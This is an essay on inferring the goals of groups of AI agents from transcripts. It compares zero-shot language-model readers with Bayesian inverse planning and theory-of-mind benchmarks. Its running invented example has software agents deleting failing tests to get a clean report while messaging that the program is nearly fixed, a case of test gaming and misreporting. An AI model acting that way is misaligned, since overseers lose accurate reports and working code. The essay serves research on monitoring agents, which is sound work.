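# Can a language model reading transcripts replace Bayesian inference of a group's goals?

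## What it means for a language model to attribute a goal to a group

Attributing a goal to someone means explaining their actions by what they are trying to achieve. People start doing this in early childhood and mostly do it without noticing. Psychologists treat it as part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) describe theory of mind as a mapping from observed actions to the mental states that caused them.

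Computer scientists call a narrower version of the problem goal recognition. An observer gets a list of candidate goals and a record of some of an agent's actions, and has to work out which goal the agent is pursuing. One method is to build an explicit model of how agents plan, then use it to compute which goal best explains the actions. Another, which takes far less work, is to give the record to a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) and ask it which goal the agent is pursuing.

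The agents under observation are now often AI systems working in groups. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines one such case, the 2026 hack of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The observer's evidence in such cases is a transcript. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses the word for the log of one agent's activity on a task: the instruction it started from, its commentary and reasoning, its calls to software tools, and what the tools returned. A group transcript is the same kind of log for several agents, including the messages they sent each other.

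### An invented example

Suppose a company sets three software agents, A, B and C, to work on a program that fails six of its forty automated tests. Each test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program and checks the result. In a shared message channel, A writes that it has found a bug in how the program handles dates, B writes that it is dealing with the remaining failures, and C writes that the program is nearly fixed.

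The record of file changes looks different. A edits the date code, and two of the six failing tests begin to pass. B deletes three of the four that still fail, and C deletes the last one. Thirty-six tests remain, and the program passes all of them.

An observer who saw only the messages would conclude that the group is repairing the program, but one who saw only the file changes would seriously consider that the goal is a clean test report. The observer can weigh these goals by asking how probable each piece of behaviour would be under each one. Agents who are repairing a program would be expected to talk about repairs, but so would agents who want a clean report and whose supervisor has asked for a repair, so the messages favour repair only a little. Deleting a failing test would be odd for agents trying to repair the program, but it is the easiest option available to agents who just want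 a clean report.

Deleting the four tests may still have been part of a competent repair, if they checked a feature that the company dropped last year. The transcript might help, for example by showing whether B opened the tests before deleting them, or it might not. A did fix something on any reading, so it is unclear whether there is a single answer to what "the group" was after.

### What "the group's goal" can mean

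Saying that a group has a goal sometimes means only that all or most of its members have it. Philosophers call this a summative account, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* attributes a version for group belief to Anthony Quinton. On this account, a group of three wants a clean report if two members, B and C, each want one, so the question about the group becomes three questions about individuals. A summative account leaves out coordination. The philosopher Michael Bratman imagines two people who both intend to paint the same house, and who each know this about the other. They might still paint it independently, staying out of each other's way by luck.

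A joint goal is a stronger notion. It is an outcome that the members coordinate their actions to bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts John Searle's case of people scattered about a park who run to a shelter when it starts to rain. If a dance troupe makes exactly the same movements as part of a performance, the dancers are doing something together and the people in the rain are not. For Searle, the difference is a special kind of intention in each dancer's head, of the form "we are doing this". Bratman explains shared intention in terms of ordinary intentions instead. Each person intends that *we* do the thing, and intends to do it because of the other's intention and through plans that mesh with the other's, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Two people who mean to paint the house together don't yet share an intention if one plans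 to paint it all green and the other all purple, because their plans don't mesh.

Bratman's version is more useful to an observer because meshing plans tend to leave traces. If B writes "I'll take the date tests, you take the rest" and C then deletes exactly the rest, that is decent evidence that B and C have a joint goal and that A is not part of it. B and C needn't have the same motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of rival parties that pass a law together, each for reasons the other finds unacceptable.

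A group can also produce a patterned outcome that nobody aimed at. For example, many people pursuing their own projects can jointly cause severe environmental damage that none of them intends. Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as acting together. Groups of language-model agents can behave in a related way. According to *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), a group whose members each see only some of the messages can settle on an answer that few of them held at first. In the software example, B might delete three tests because it judges them obsolete, and C might delete one because it runs too slowly. The report would then come out clean, although no agent had that goal.

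### What an observer can get wrong

An observer can be right or wrong about individual members' goals, as long as some fact determines what each member's goal is. The same is true of a joint goal, but the relevant facts are relations between members: who told whom what, and whether C would have changed its plan if B had changed its own. With an unintended pattern, the observer can be right that it occurred and about what caused it, but there is no group goal to be right about. Saying "they were trying to get a clean report" is then a mistake, even if it predicts the final state perfectly.

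Some would reject that last step because they hold that all talk of what groups want is a useful fiction. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, extend the doubt to single agents. A mouse heading for some cheese in a maze might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and it might or might not still go if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. They argue that several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, and that a measure of goal-directedness therefore describes the fit between a system and the observer's modelling framework. Goals are even harder to attribute when there are two mice. If one turns away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and its answer depends on whether it thinks they are competing.

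The objection about how finely to specify a goal is hard to answer, and it applies to every test in this area. It matters less when the candidate goals predict different actions, as "repair the program" and "get a clean report" do when a test is hard to pass honestly. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are willing to keep such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state the assumptions and use the tools only in suitable settings.

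Experimenters mostly get around the difficulty by planting goals. They give the agents a goal and hide it from the observer, so they know the right answer in advance. By choosing the instruction, they also decide how specific the answer must be. In principle, they could plant all of the cases above by giving each agent the same instruction privately, telling the agents to coordinate, or giving them separate innocent instructions whose combined effect looks like a plan. In the last case, the correct answer would be that the group has no joint goal, and an observer whose list of candidates lacks that option will get it wrong.

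A planted goal is only an instruction, and an agent's behaviour can stray from it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal square in small grid mazes. Some mazes contained a key that opened nothing. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. An observer who reported that the agent had some interest in the key would score lower when judged against the planted goal, but would arguably have noticed something real. Arghal and colleagues also point out that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. If B had tried to repair the program and broken it further, its file changes might look like sabotage.

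### The observers

A zero-shot reader is a language model that names or ranks goals from a transcript, with no training, examples or planning model supplied for the task. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tests such a reader on single agents. The prompt contains the rules of a small artificial world, its starting state, the candidate goals, and some of the agent's actions in order. The model gives the candidates scores that add up to one, lists the goals tied for the top, and then explains its answer. Because the explanation comes after the scores, it cannot have guided them. The procedure does not require the model to derive its scores from a plan. *TerraLingua* (2026) includes a looser prompt for group transcripts, in which a language model reads a group's log and messages, tags events and behaviours from a fixed list, quotes the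 lines it relies on, and rates its confidence from 0 (a guess) to 10 (direct evidence). A complication peculiar to this kind of observer is that the reader and the agents may share a base model, the pretrained network from which developers make different assistants and agents by further training, and so may reason and write in similar ways.

For each candidate goal, an explicit inverse planner computes what a reasonably competent agent would do and how probable that makes the observed actions. It then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to turn these results into probabilities for the goals. In the software example, somebody would first have to write down which moves were open to the agents, how much effort each move took, and which goals were possible. The method also needs agents that pursue their goals at least roughly efficiently. *Structured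 Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) presents a system that learns from simulated examples and relies on the same assumption. The paper acknowledges that strongly irrational or adversarial behaviour would break the link between intention and action, which is a problem if the observer's job is to catch agents with something to hide.

In a hybrid observer, a language model supplies some of the pieces (hypotheses, likelihoods or code) and Bayes' rule combines them. Ying, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, built one for a human and a robot who cooperate in a maze to fetch one of four gems. For each gem, a planner calculates how likely the pair's moves are, and GPT-3, an early large language model, estimates how likely the human's spoken instruction is under the corresponding plan. GPT-3 is never asked which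 gem the team wants. To keep the calculation manageable, Ying and colleagues treat the pair as a single agent with one goal and one plan. The observer therefore assumes a joint goal, so it can infer which gem the pair is after but cannot detect that they don't share a goal. Applied unchanged to A, B and C, it would look for the one goal that best explains an honest repair and four deletions together.

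### When a reader counts as a substitute

Whether a zero-shot reader can replace inverse planning depends on what the replacement has to do. Hu and colleagues distinguish giving the same answers as people from reaching them by the same computation. They imagine an engineer who hears that animals pass a test of self-recognition by touching a red dot on their own forehead after seeing it in a mirror. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes the test, but nobody should conclude from this that it recognises itself.

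A substitute doesn't strictly need the same computation, so it seems fair to judge readers by their answers. There are four standards in play:

- The reader matches human judgments of the same transcript.
- It recovers a goal that the experimenters know.
- Its probabilities match how often it is right, so that of the answers to which it gives 80%, about 80% are correct. Statisticians call this calibration.
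- Its answers stay stable under changes that shouldn't matter, such as new names for the agents or a new order for the list of candidates.

Agreement with human raters is a poor measure of whether a reader has found the goal when the raters are wrong. If they believe the messages in the software example, a reader that agrees with them makes the same mistake. A reader and the raters can also agree when neither knows the goal. Ying and colleagues found that their observer's probabilities correlated with human ones at 0.925 when neither saw the human's instruction (1 would be perfect agreement). Before the team had moved, people in that condition gave the true gem an average probability of 0.23 and the observer gave it 0.25, which is chance with four gems. With the instruction, the correlation rose to 0.965. In both conditions, the observer put slightly more probability on the true goal than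 people did, so a perfect imitation of the raters would have been slightly worse at finding the goal.

Recovering the right goal and being well calibrated are also separate abilities. An observer that always gives each of four equally common goals a probability of 25% is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help identify the goal. Another observer could be right in most cases but overconfident, because it claims near-certainty in all of them. Gusmão and colleagues count an answer as correct if the true goal is among those tied for the top score. When the observer saw only a tenth of the actions, GPT-OSS-20B was correct on 67.3% of problems, against 44.8% for a conventional algorithm that counts steps any agent with a given goal must take. But the language model named 4.9 goals on average and the algorithm 1.3. With a penalty for naming extra goals, the algorithm does better, at 39.4%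 to 27.6%. Gusmão and colleagues also read the models' explanations and found the models overconfident when they had little evidence. For instance, GPT-4o settled on one goal when several fitted the observed action equally well.

Stability comes closest to testing the computation from outside, since showing the mirror robot a red dot on a wall would expose how it works. But stability guarantees little by itself. A reader that answers "repair" to every transcript is perfectly stable, so a proper perturbation test also includes small changes that *should* alter the answer. Gusmão and colleagues report that language models neglect candidates in the middle of the list and that GPT-4o tends to favor the first one. They did not systematically reorder the lists, so the size of the effect is unknown. Explicit inference can also be unstable. Ying and colleagues noticed that their observer's conclusions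 could shift when the human merely stood still for a few extra steps. This could be a problem with software agents, which spend much of their time waiting.

Recovery and calibration can only be measured when someone already knows the group's goal. For a transcript from real use, we can measure only stability and agreement with people, and a reader can do well on both while being wrong about the goal.

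## Theory: what explicit inference computes for a group

Inverse planning works back from an agent's actions to its goal, whereas an ordinary planner is given the goal and works out the actions. The calculation is fairly simple for one agent in a maze. Most of it carries over to groups, but a group requires more assumptions and a lot more computing.

### One agent in a maze

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) used the method as a theory of how people judge each other's goals. Participants watched short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked locations, A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each location was to be the dot's goal.

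Calculating the same judgment starts with the list of candidate goals and a prior, which is the probability of each goal before the dot has moved. If nothing favours any of the three locations, each has a prior probability of one third.

Inference also needs a planner. The dot can stay put or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares, unless a wall blocks the move. Staying or moving straight carries a penalty of 1, and moving diagonally carries a penalty of √2, until the dot reaches its goal. For any goal, the planner gives each available action a value, Q, which is minus the total penalty the dot should expect if it takes that action now and then heads for the goal. A step along the shortest route to A has a high Q if the goal is A and often a lower one if the goal is B.

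If agents always took the action with the highest Q, a single clumsy step would rule out the true goal for good. The choice rule therefore makes better actions more probable without making them certain:

P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(β × Q)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". You compute exp(βQ) for every available action and divide each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the agent picks its best action. At β = 0 it acts at random, and when β is large it almost never makes a mistake. With two actions, one of them better by a single step, an agent with β = 0.5 takes the better one 62% of the time and an agent with β = 2 takes it 88% of the time.

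Multiplying the probabilities of the successive actions gives the likelihood of the whole path under that goal. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood with the prior:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Doing this for every goal and dividing by the total gives the posterior.

The inferred goal depends partly on routes the agent didn't take. Some of the mazes had a solid wall in the middle, and going around it was the shortest way to both A and B. In others, the wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B. A path around the solid wall left A and B about equally probable, but the same path made B less probable when there was a gap, because an agent heading for B would have gone through it. Participants' ratings shifted in the same way.

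Baker and colleagues compared several versions of the model. With one fixed goal per agent, the model's probabilities correlated with people's ratings at 0.82, and allowing the agent to change goals along the way raised the correlation to 0.97. But a simple heuristic based only on the agent's latest move reached 0.96. The heuristic did much worse in a later experiment, where participants saw up to four complete paths and predicted which way the same agent would go from a new starting point. Its correlation there was 0.54, compared with 0.96 for a version of the model in which agents can have subgoals on the way to a final goal. An observer can therefore match inverse planning on easy cases without doing anything like it, which is a reason to be careful with any test made up mostly of easy cases.

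The best-fitting β also depended on whether the model allowed goals to change. In the first experiment it was 0.5 for the fixed-goal version and 2.0 for the version with changing goals, although the animations and participants were the same. A model that cannot represent a change of goal can only explain a detour as an error by the agent. β therefore depends partly on how erratic the agent is and partly on what the model's list of goals leaves out.

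### Agents who plan badly

The choice rule describes an agent that knows the value of each action and sometimes chooses a worse one by mistake. People also sometimes plan badly, looking only a few steps ahead and committing to a plan that turns out not to work. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models errors in planning instead of errors in acting. Its simulated agent draws a random search budget, which caps how many future states it examines. The agent searches with some randomness until the budget runs out, then follows a partial plan to a promising state it found. When the plan ends or something unexpected happens, it plans again.

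An observer can't enumerate every partial plan that such an agent might have made, so the method keeps a sample of guesses. Each guess pairs a goal with a plan, which the method extends only when the agent reaches its end. Guesses that predict the observed path gain weight, and the method drops those with little weight. The total weight of the guesses that share a goal approximates that goal's posterior probability.

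The sampling method can save a lot of computing time. In a simulated computer-intrusion problem with 20 possible goals, it took an average of 28 seconds per observed step, and three quarters of the way through a run it ranked the true goal first in 87% of cases. A standard approach that tries to work out a complete policy for every goal in advance took 1,069 seconds and did no better than chance, because its calculation hadn't converged.

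Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared the method with human judgments, using a maze in which coloured gems lie behind locked doors and each key works once. In one run, the agent picks up a key, then turns back for a second one. Under the baseline's ordinary choice rule, undoing a move is a fairly common slip, so turning back changed little and the baseline continued to rate the wrong gem as more likely. The limited-planning model assumes that the agent plans only a little way ahead, so turning back suggests that the agent has just noticed it needs another key, which makes sense for only one of the gems. Over ten runs, the correlation with average human judgments was 0.89 for the limited-planning model and 0.51 for the baseline. Only eight people took part, so I trust the direction of the difference more than its size.

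The method still has to assume a particular kind of bad planner. On a task in which agents stack lettered blocks to spell words, it ranked the true goal first in 87% of cases when the simulated agents estimated their distance from the goal the way it assumed, and in 43% when they used a much cruder estimate. Part of the drop comes from the agents' behaviour, which was closer to random and would be hard for anyone to interpret. With real people the method reached 73% on the same task, so a roughly right model of planning can be good enough. A language-model agent that loses track of its instructions halfway through a job would fail in a different way, and the method would need to model that too.

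### Building plans for a group

With several agents, the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do. An early paper, *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009), used inverse planning to infer whether one agent is helping another or getting in its way. Pairs are a special case because the only question is whether the two cooperate. With three agents, two can cooperate to compete with the third.

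Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, construct group plans from three operations:

- Best response computes the best plan for a single agent, given an environment in which everyone else's behaviour is already fixed.
- Joint planning treats several agents as one "team-agent" that controls all their moves and maximises the sum of their rewards. Each member then carries out its part.
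- Replace takes agents whose behaviour is already settled and makes them part of the environment, a bit like moving obstacles. This leaves a game with fewer players.

The output of each operation can be the input to another. For example, A may expect B and C to work together against it. To model A's plan, we first give A a simple default behaviour, such as moving at random, and use the replace operation to make this simple A part of the environment. B and C are now the only players, so joint planning produces their best coordinated response. We then use replace to make B and C, following that joint plan, part of the environment for A. A best response in this game is a plan for A that anticipates the alliance.

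Shum and colleagues call such a structure a composable team hierarchy. The observer applies Bayes' rule to hierarchies, as the maze observer did to goals. It multiplies the prior probability of a hierarchy by the probability of each agent's observed moves under it, calculated with the same exponential choice rule. Because A can anticipate B, who anticipates A, and so on, the depth has no natural limit, and the observer has to set one.

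With team hierarchies, Shum and colleagues' observer can weigh the hypothesis that two agents are working together against the hypothesis that each is acting for itself, and can find the second more likely. Ying and colleagues' observer can't do this, because joint planning was in effect its only hypothesis. However, Shum and colleagues take the agents' rewards as known, so their observer infers only who is working with whom.

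### Two hunters and a stag

In an invented example, two hunters each stand between a stag and a hare. Catching the stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. If they are hunting jointly, a step towards the stag has a Q of 3 and a step towards the hare has a Q of 1. If they are hunting separately, the stag is out of reach, so the values are 0 and 1. The two hypotheses have equal priors. Both hunters step towards the stag.

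With β = 1, a hunter in a joint hunt takes this step with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88. In separate hunts, the probability is e⁰/(e⁰ + e¹), or about 0.27. Both hunters took the step, so we square these probabilities to get likelihoods of 0.776 for a joint hunt and 0.072 for separate hunts. The posterior probability of a joint hunt is 0.776/(0.776 + 0.072), or about 0.91.

With β = 0.5, the same steps have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.38, and the posterior is 0.79. The observer now assumes that the hunters are more erratic, so their moves are weaker evidence of their goal.

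With a lower prior, the change in β that moved the posterior from 0.91 to 0.79 can move it below one half. If only one pair in ten hunts jointly, the posterior is 0.54 with β = 1 and 0.29 with β = 0.5. Two observers who used these two values of β would then disagree about whether this is probably a joint hunt, even if they agreed on the moves, the prior and every value of Q.

Only the product of β and Q enters the formula, so doubling every Q and halving β changes nothing. Whether β = 1 counts as "moderately rational" therefore depends on the units chosen for the rewards.

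A single move can also change the posterior substantially. With equal priors and β = 1 again, and the values of Q unchanged, the posterior for a joint hunt falls from 0.91 to 0.64 if one hunter then turns towards the hare.

### Comparing the calculation with people

Shum and colleagues ran a larger version of this game with 37 participants. Each of nine scenes had three hunters, two stags and two hares on a grid. A hare was worth one point to whoever caught it. To catch a stag, at least two hunters had to enter its square at the same moment, and they split its 20 points. The stags moved away from nearby hunters, so hunters had to corner them. The game ended as soon as anyone caught anything.

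Participants watched each scene a few moves at a time. At three points they used a slider to rate whether A and B, B and C, and C and A were cooperating, which produced 81 averaged ratings. The model started with all hierarchies of the lowest depth equally probable and used β = 1.

A single move was often enough for both people and the model to pick out the teams. In one scene, B and C seemed to be closing in on a stag, but C grabbed a hare at the last minute, and this overturned the judgment that they were a team. Shum and colleagues report that the model explained much of the variance in people's ratings when it averaged over all the hierarchies, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Using only the most likely hierarchy reproduced the coarse pattern of the ratings but did not capture people's uncertainty.

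In a second experiment with the same scenes, participants predicted each hunter's next move. The model's predictions correlated with theirs at above 0.7, and it did better than models in which every agent best-responds to the others and nobody plans jointly. Shum and colleagues raised β to 5 for this experiment because participants had to pick one action instead of adjusting a slider. That's sensible when modelling people's answers, but it means β changed while the hunters and scenes stayed the same.

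The model was generally more confident than the participants. In one scene, though, people concluded sooner than the model that B and C were a team, and giving cooperative hierarchies a higher prior brought the model's judgments closer to theirs. Perhaps people do expect cooperation, but adjusting a prior after seeing the results can remove much of the mismatch whether or not they do.

These comparisons test agreement with human judgment, the first of the four standards set out earlier. They don't measure how often the model would recover a team structure that the experimenters had set in advance. They also don't rule out a simple shortcut. Team members in these scenes have to converge on the same square, so the rule "hunters who approach the same stag are a team" might do quite well. Shum and colleagues varied the layouts to make shortcuts less effective, and they propose future tests with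 doors and blocked paths, where convergence would not show who is on a team.

### How the hypotheses multiply

Three agents can form teams in five ways: all together, all separate, or any one of the three alone while the other two pair up. Ten agents can form teams in 115,975 ways. Each team also has a goal. With four possible goals per team, there are 4 hypotheses if three agents form one team, 3 × 4² = 48 if they split into a pair and a single agent, and 4³ = 64 if they are all separate, for a total of 116. For ten agents, the total is about 305 million.

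The list needs separate entries for "A, B and C are jointly pursuing a clean test report" and "A, B and C each want a clean test report", because an observer who merges them to shorten the list can no longer detect coordination.

For real groups, inference must also account for teams that change over time and agents that abandon plans or interleave several activities, as Banerjee and Kraemer do in *Branch and Price for Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*. A standard version of multi-agent plan recognition is NP-complete when the number of agents can vary, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

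A search can still avoid most of the computation when the problem has the right structure. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning...* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) tests such a search on four simulated agents who stack blocks in two teams of two. Each team has its own seven blocks and a target stack of two to four blocks in a set order, which gives it 1,092 possible goals. The agents can be paired in three ways, and the pairs can be assigned to the workspaces in two ways, so the observer faces 6 × 1,092² = 7,154,784 complete hypotheses at every step.

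Their method replaces the planner with a neural network trained to do the stacking, with the team's identity and goal as part of its input. To score a hypothesis, the program inputs the hypothetical team and goal and reads off the probability the network assigns to each action the agents actually took. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over agents and steps.

The score of a complete hypothesis is the sum of two logarithmic scores, one for each team with its goal, so the program needs only 13,104 team-goal scores to represent all seven million hypotheses. It keeps the ten best complete hypotheses found so far and uses them to discard others in groups. For example, if the tenth-best scores −20 and the best goals for the two teams in another pairing score −15 and −12, no hypothesis in that pairing can score above −27, and the program can drop all 1,192,464 of its combinations.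 Scores also never rise as new actions come in, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. An old score is therefore still an upper bound, and the program can often rule out a pairing without updating its scores.

At the final step, the search built 10 complete hypotheses instead of 7,154,784. It found the same top hypothesis as an exhaustive search at every step and the same final top ten. It cut running time by a factor of only 2.43 to 2.91, because the program still had to update roughly half of the team-goal scores, or more when the agents' actions were noisier.

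The observer's final answer was correct in every condition. The observer identified the teams after 1.6 steps on average, but identified the full set of goals only after 6.4 to 7.2 steps. The runs lasted 7.0 to 8.4 steps, so the stacks were nearly finished by then.

The test was also easy. Thomas and colleagues used five runs at each noise level, the observer saw every state and action, and the teams couldn't interfere with each other. The shortcut works only if each team's score is independent of the other team's goal. This fails when one team's moves make sense only as a response to another's plans, as when B and C gang up on A. Every hypothesis on the list also has the agents working in pairs, so the program would have named two teams even if the four agents had been acting separately.

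### Why behaviour alone is not enough

In all of this work, researchers supplied the model of how agents plan. It would be better to learn that model from the agents' behaviour at the same time as their goals, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavioural data alone, however much there is, can't determine both.

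An agent can be described by a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour, including the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and any pair for which p(R) = π explains it perfectly. Every reward function has such a planner, even if it is only one that produces π regardless of the reward function.

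Agent B, from the earlier software example, deleted three failing tests. B may want a clean report and be good at getting what it wants. It may instead value nothing except deleting those three tests at that moment, or have no preferences and simply behave this way. It may even want the report to look as bad as possible and be reliably wrong about how to achieve that. In the stag hunt, reversing the sign of every Q and setting β to −1 leaves the probability of every move unchanged.

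More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already allow the observer to know what the agent would do in every possible situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner, and the silly explanations are about as short as any. Every pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and "it values whatever it does" adds only a few instructions to that. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds little more than two minus signs. An explanation that a person would find sensible has to specify which biases the agent has and how strong they are.

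The claims about the silly explanations and the reversed ones have proofs, given a reasonable choice of programming language. The claim that the sensible explanation is substantially longer is only a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments about how complicated human irrationality is.

In Bayes' rule, the likelihood of some behaviour given a goal is an average over possible planners, weighted by each planner's probability. Without those weights, the likelihood is undefined. The choice rule with a fixed β avoids this problem by putting all the weight on one planner.

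I don't think this makes inverse planning hopeless. Nobody seriously suspects B of being perfectly anti-rational, and people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these "normative assumptions" don't come from observation alone. An inverse planner has only the assumptions its designers put in. A language model trained on human writing may have picked up some of ours, but we would need to test that.

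The more ordinary ambiguities are harder to dismiss. B may be a competent agent that wants a clean report, or an agent that wants a repair but is bad at telling which tests are obsolete. Experimenters can reduce this ambiguity by planting known goals in agents, recording what they do, and fitting a planner to the results, which can then be used on other agents of the same kind. This assumes that agents plan the same way when the observer doesn't know their goal, and an agent that is hiding something may well plan differently.

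### What a transcript leaves out

The table compares what the calculation needs with what an observer has in the stag hunt and in a typical group transcript.

| Ingredient | In the stag hunt | In a group transcript |
|---|---|---|
| States | Every position on the grid | Whatever the tools returned and the agents mentioned |
| Actions | Four moves, or staying put | The actions taken, with no list of alternatives |
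| Candidate goals | Known rewards and a list of team hierarchies | The original instruction, with no list of other goals |
| Planner | A search program that knows the rules | None |
| β | 1 or 5, set by the researchers | None |

The missing alternatives matter because what an action suggests about an agent's goals depends on what else the agent could have done. Going around the wall counted against B only because the observer could see the gap. Similarly, deleting a test looks much worse if the agent could have fixed the code in five minutes than if the code was beyond repair. A log of B's actions may not show whether the code could have been fixed.

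Messages are also hard to handle, because an observer that treats "the program is nearly fixed" as an action needs the probability that an agent would write it under each goal. A planner for mazes or file edits doesn't supply that probability, so hybrid observers get it from a language model. The observer must treat written reasoning the same way, since an agent's account of its goal is also behaviour to explain.

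Somebody therefore has to fill in most of the table by hand, and any mistakes they make carry over into the posterior. Leaving out a candidate goal is especially dangerous because the probabilities still add up to one. If the two hunters are really walking separately to a river behind the stag, an observer who hasn't considered the river still reports a joint hunt with a probability of 0.91. Adding the river to the list, with the same prior as the others and the same values of Q as the joint hunt, lowers that probability to 0.48.

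A posterior like this can't be treated as the correct answer when scoring a zero-shot reader. If the reader gives a joint hunt 50% and the inverse planner gives it 91%, the reader may have misread the evidence, or it may have taken the river into account. Only a planted goal can show which was closer. With the explicit calculation, though, anyone can change β or add a candidate goal, rerun it, and see how much of the 91% came from the hunters' actions.

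## Benchmark evidence: theory-of-mind tests and small changes to them

A language model has no β to adjust, so the main way to find out how it reaches an answer is to change what it reads. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with the false-belief task, which psychologists developed in the 1980s to study the age at which children understand that other people can be wrong.

### The false-belief task

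In a false-belief task, the participant knows something that a character in a story doesn't. In the best-known version, which psychologists call unexpected transfer, Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The participant has to say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. A child who answers "the box" is reporting what the child knows, not what Sally believes.

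In the other common version, unexpected contents, a container has a misleading label. One item describes a bag of popcorn whose label reads "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, which she has never seen before. She can't see inside it, and she reads the label. The experimenter then gives a language model the start of a sentence and records the probability it assigns to each ending:

- Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of... The answer is popcorn, and the question checks that the model has kept track of the facts.
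- Sam believes that the bag is full of... The answer is chocolate.
- Sam is delighted to have found the bag, and she loves eating... The answer is chocolate again, because Sam is pleased about what she thinks she has found.

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, gave these answers probabilities of 100%, 99% and 82%. The question about what Sam loves eating is the closest of the three to goal attribution, because the model has to infer what she wants from her reaction.

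### Early scores

The popcorn item comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), which suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of training. The published version (2024) uses forty tasks of eight stories each: one false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model must get all eight stories right to solve a task, so one that attributes a false belief to everybody solves none. Two models of the GPT-3.5 generation solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote the tasks by hand, to prevent models from relying on memorised examples.

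*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on a broader set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection, but badly on faux pas, in which a speaker unknowingly says something awkward. LLaMA2 outperformed people only on faux pas. Follow-up tests suggested that LLaMA2 tended to attribute ignorance whatever the story, which is the right answer for a faux pas, while GPT-4 could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it. LLaMA2 therefore scored higher than GPT-4 on faux pas despite being worse at the inference the test was meant to measure.

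False belief may also be an unusually easy part of theory of mind for a language model. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests many abilities with newly written items. GPT-4 scored 75.3% overall, compared with 86.1% for people, but it did better than people on the false-belief items.

### Eight small changes

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed the popcorn story so that Sam no longer had a reason to be wrong. In one version, the bag is transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn and should believe the bag contains it, whatever is on the label. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

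Ullman made similar changes to a transfer story. In the original story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves for school, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves for work, and John comes home. The table lists all eight changes, with the probability that GPT-3.5 assigned to the wrong belief.

| Story | Change | What the character should believe | Probability of the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|---|
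| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | It contains popcorn | 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam can't read | Nothing in particular | 98% |
| Popcorn | A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | It contains popcorn | 97% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | It contains popcorn | 87% |
| Cat | Both containers are transparent | The cat is in the box | 94% |
| Cat | The cat sits on the containers instead of in them, and John looks around the room | The cat is on the box | 97% |
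| Cat | Mark phones John to tell him about the move, and John believes him | The cat is in the box | 97% |
| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The cat is in the box | 99% |

The answers were also inconsistent with each other. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to Mark thinking the cat was in the basket, but only 54% to him looking for it there. With the transparent bag, it assigned a 95% probability to Sam believing she had found chocolate, yet it rated popcorn as the more likely reason for her delight.

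An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported "chocolate" for that last question too. The prompt had contained an accidental double space before one sentence, and Ullman's best explanation is that this irrelevant change altered GPT-3.5's answer.

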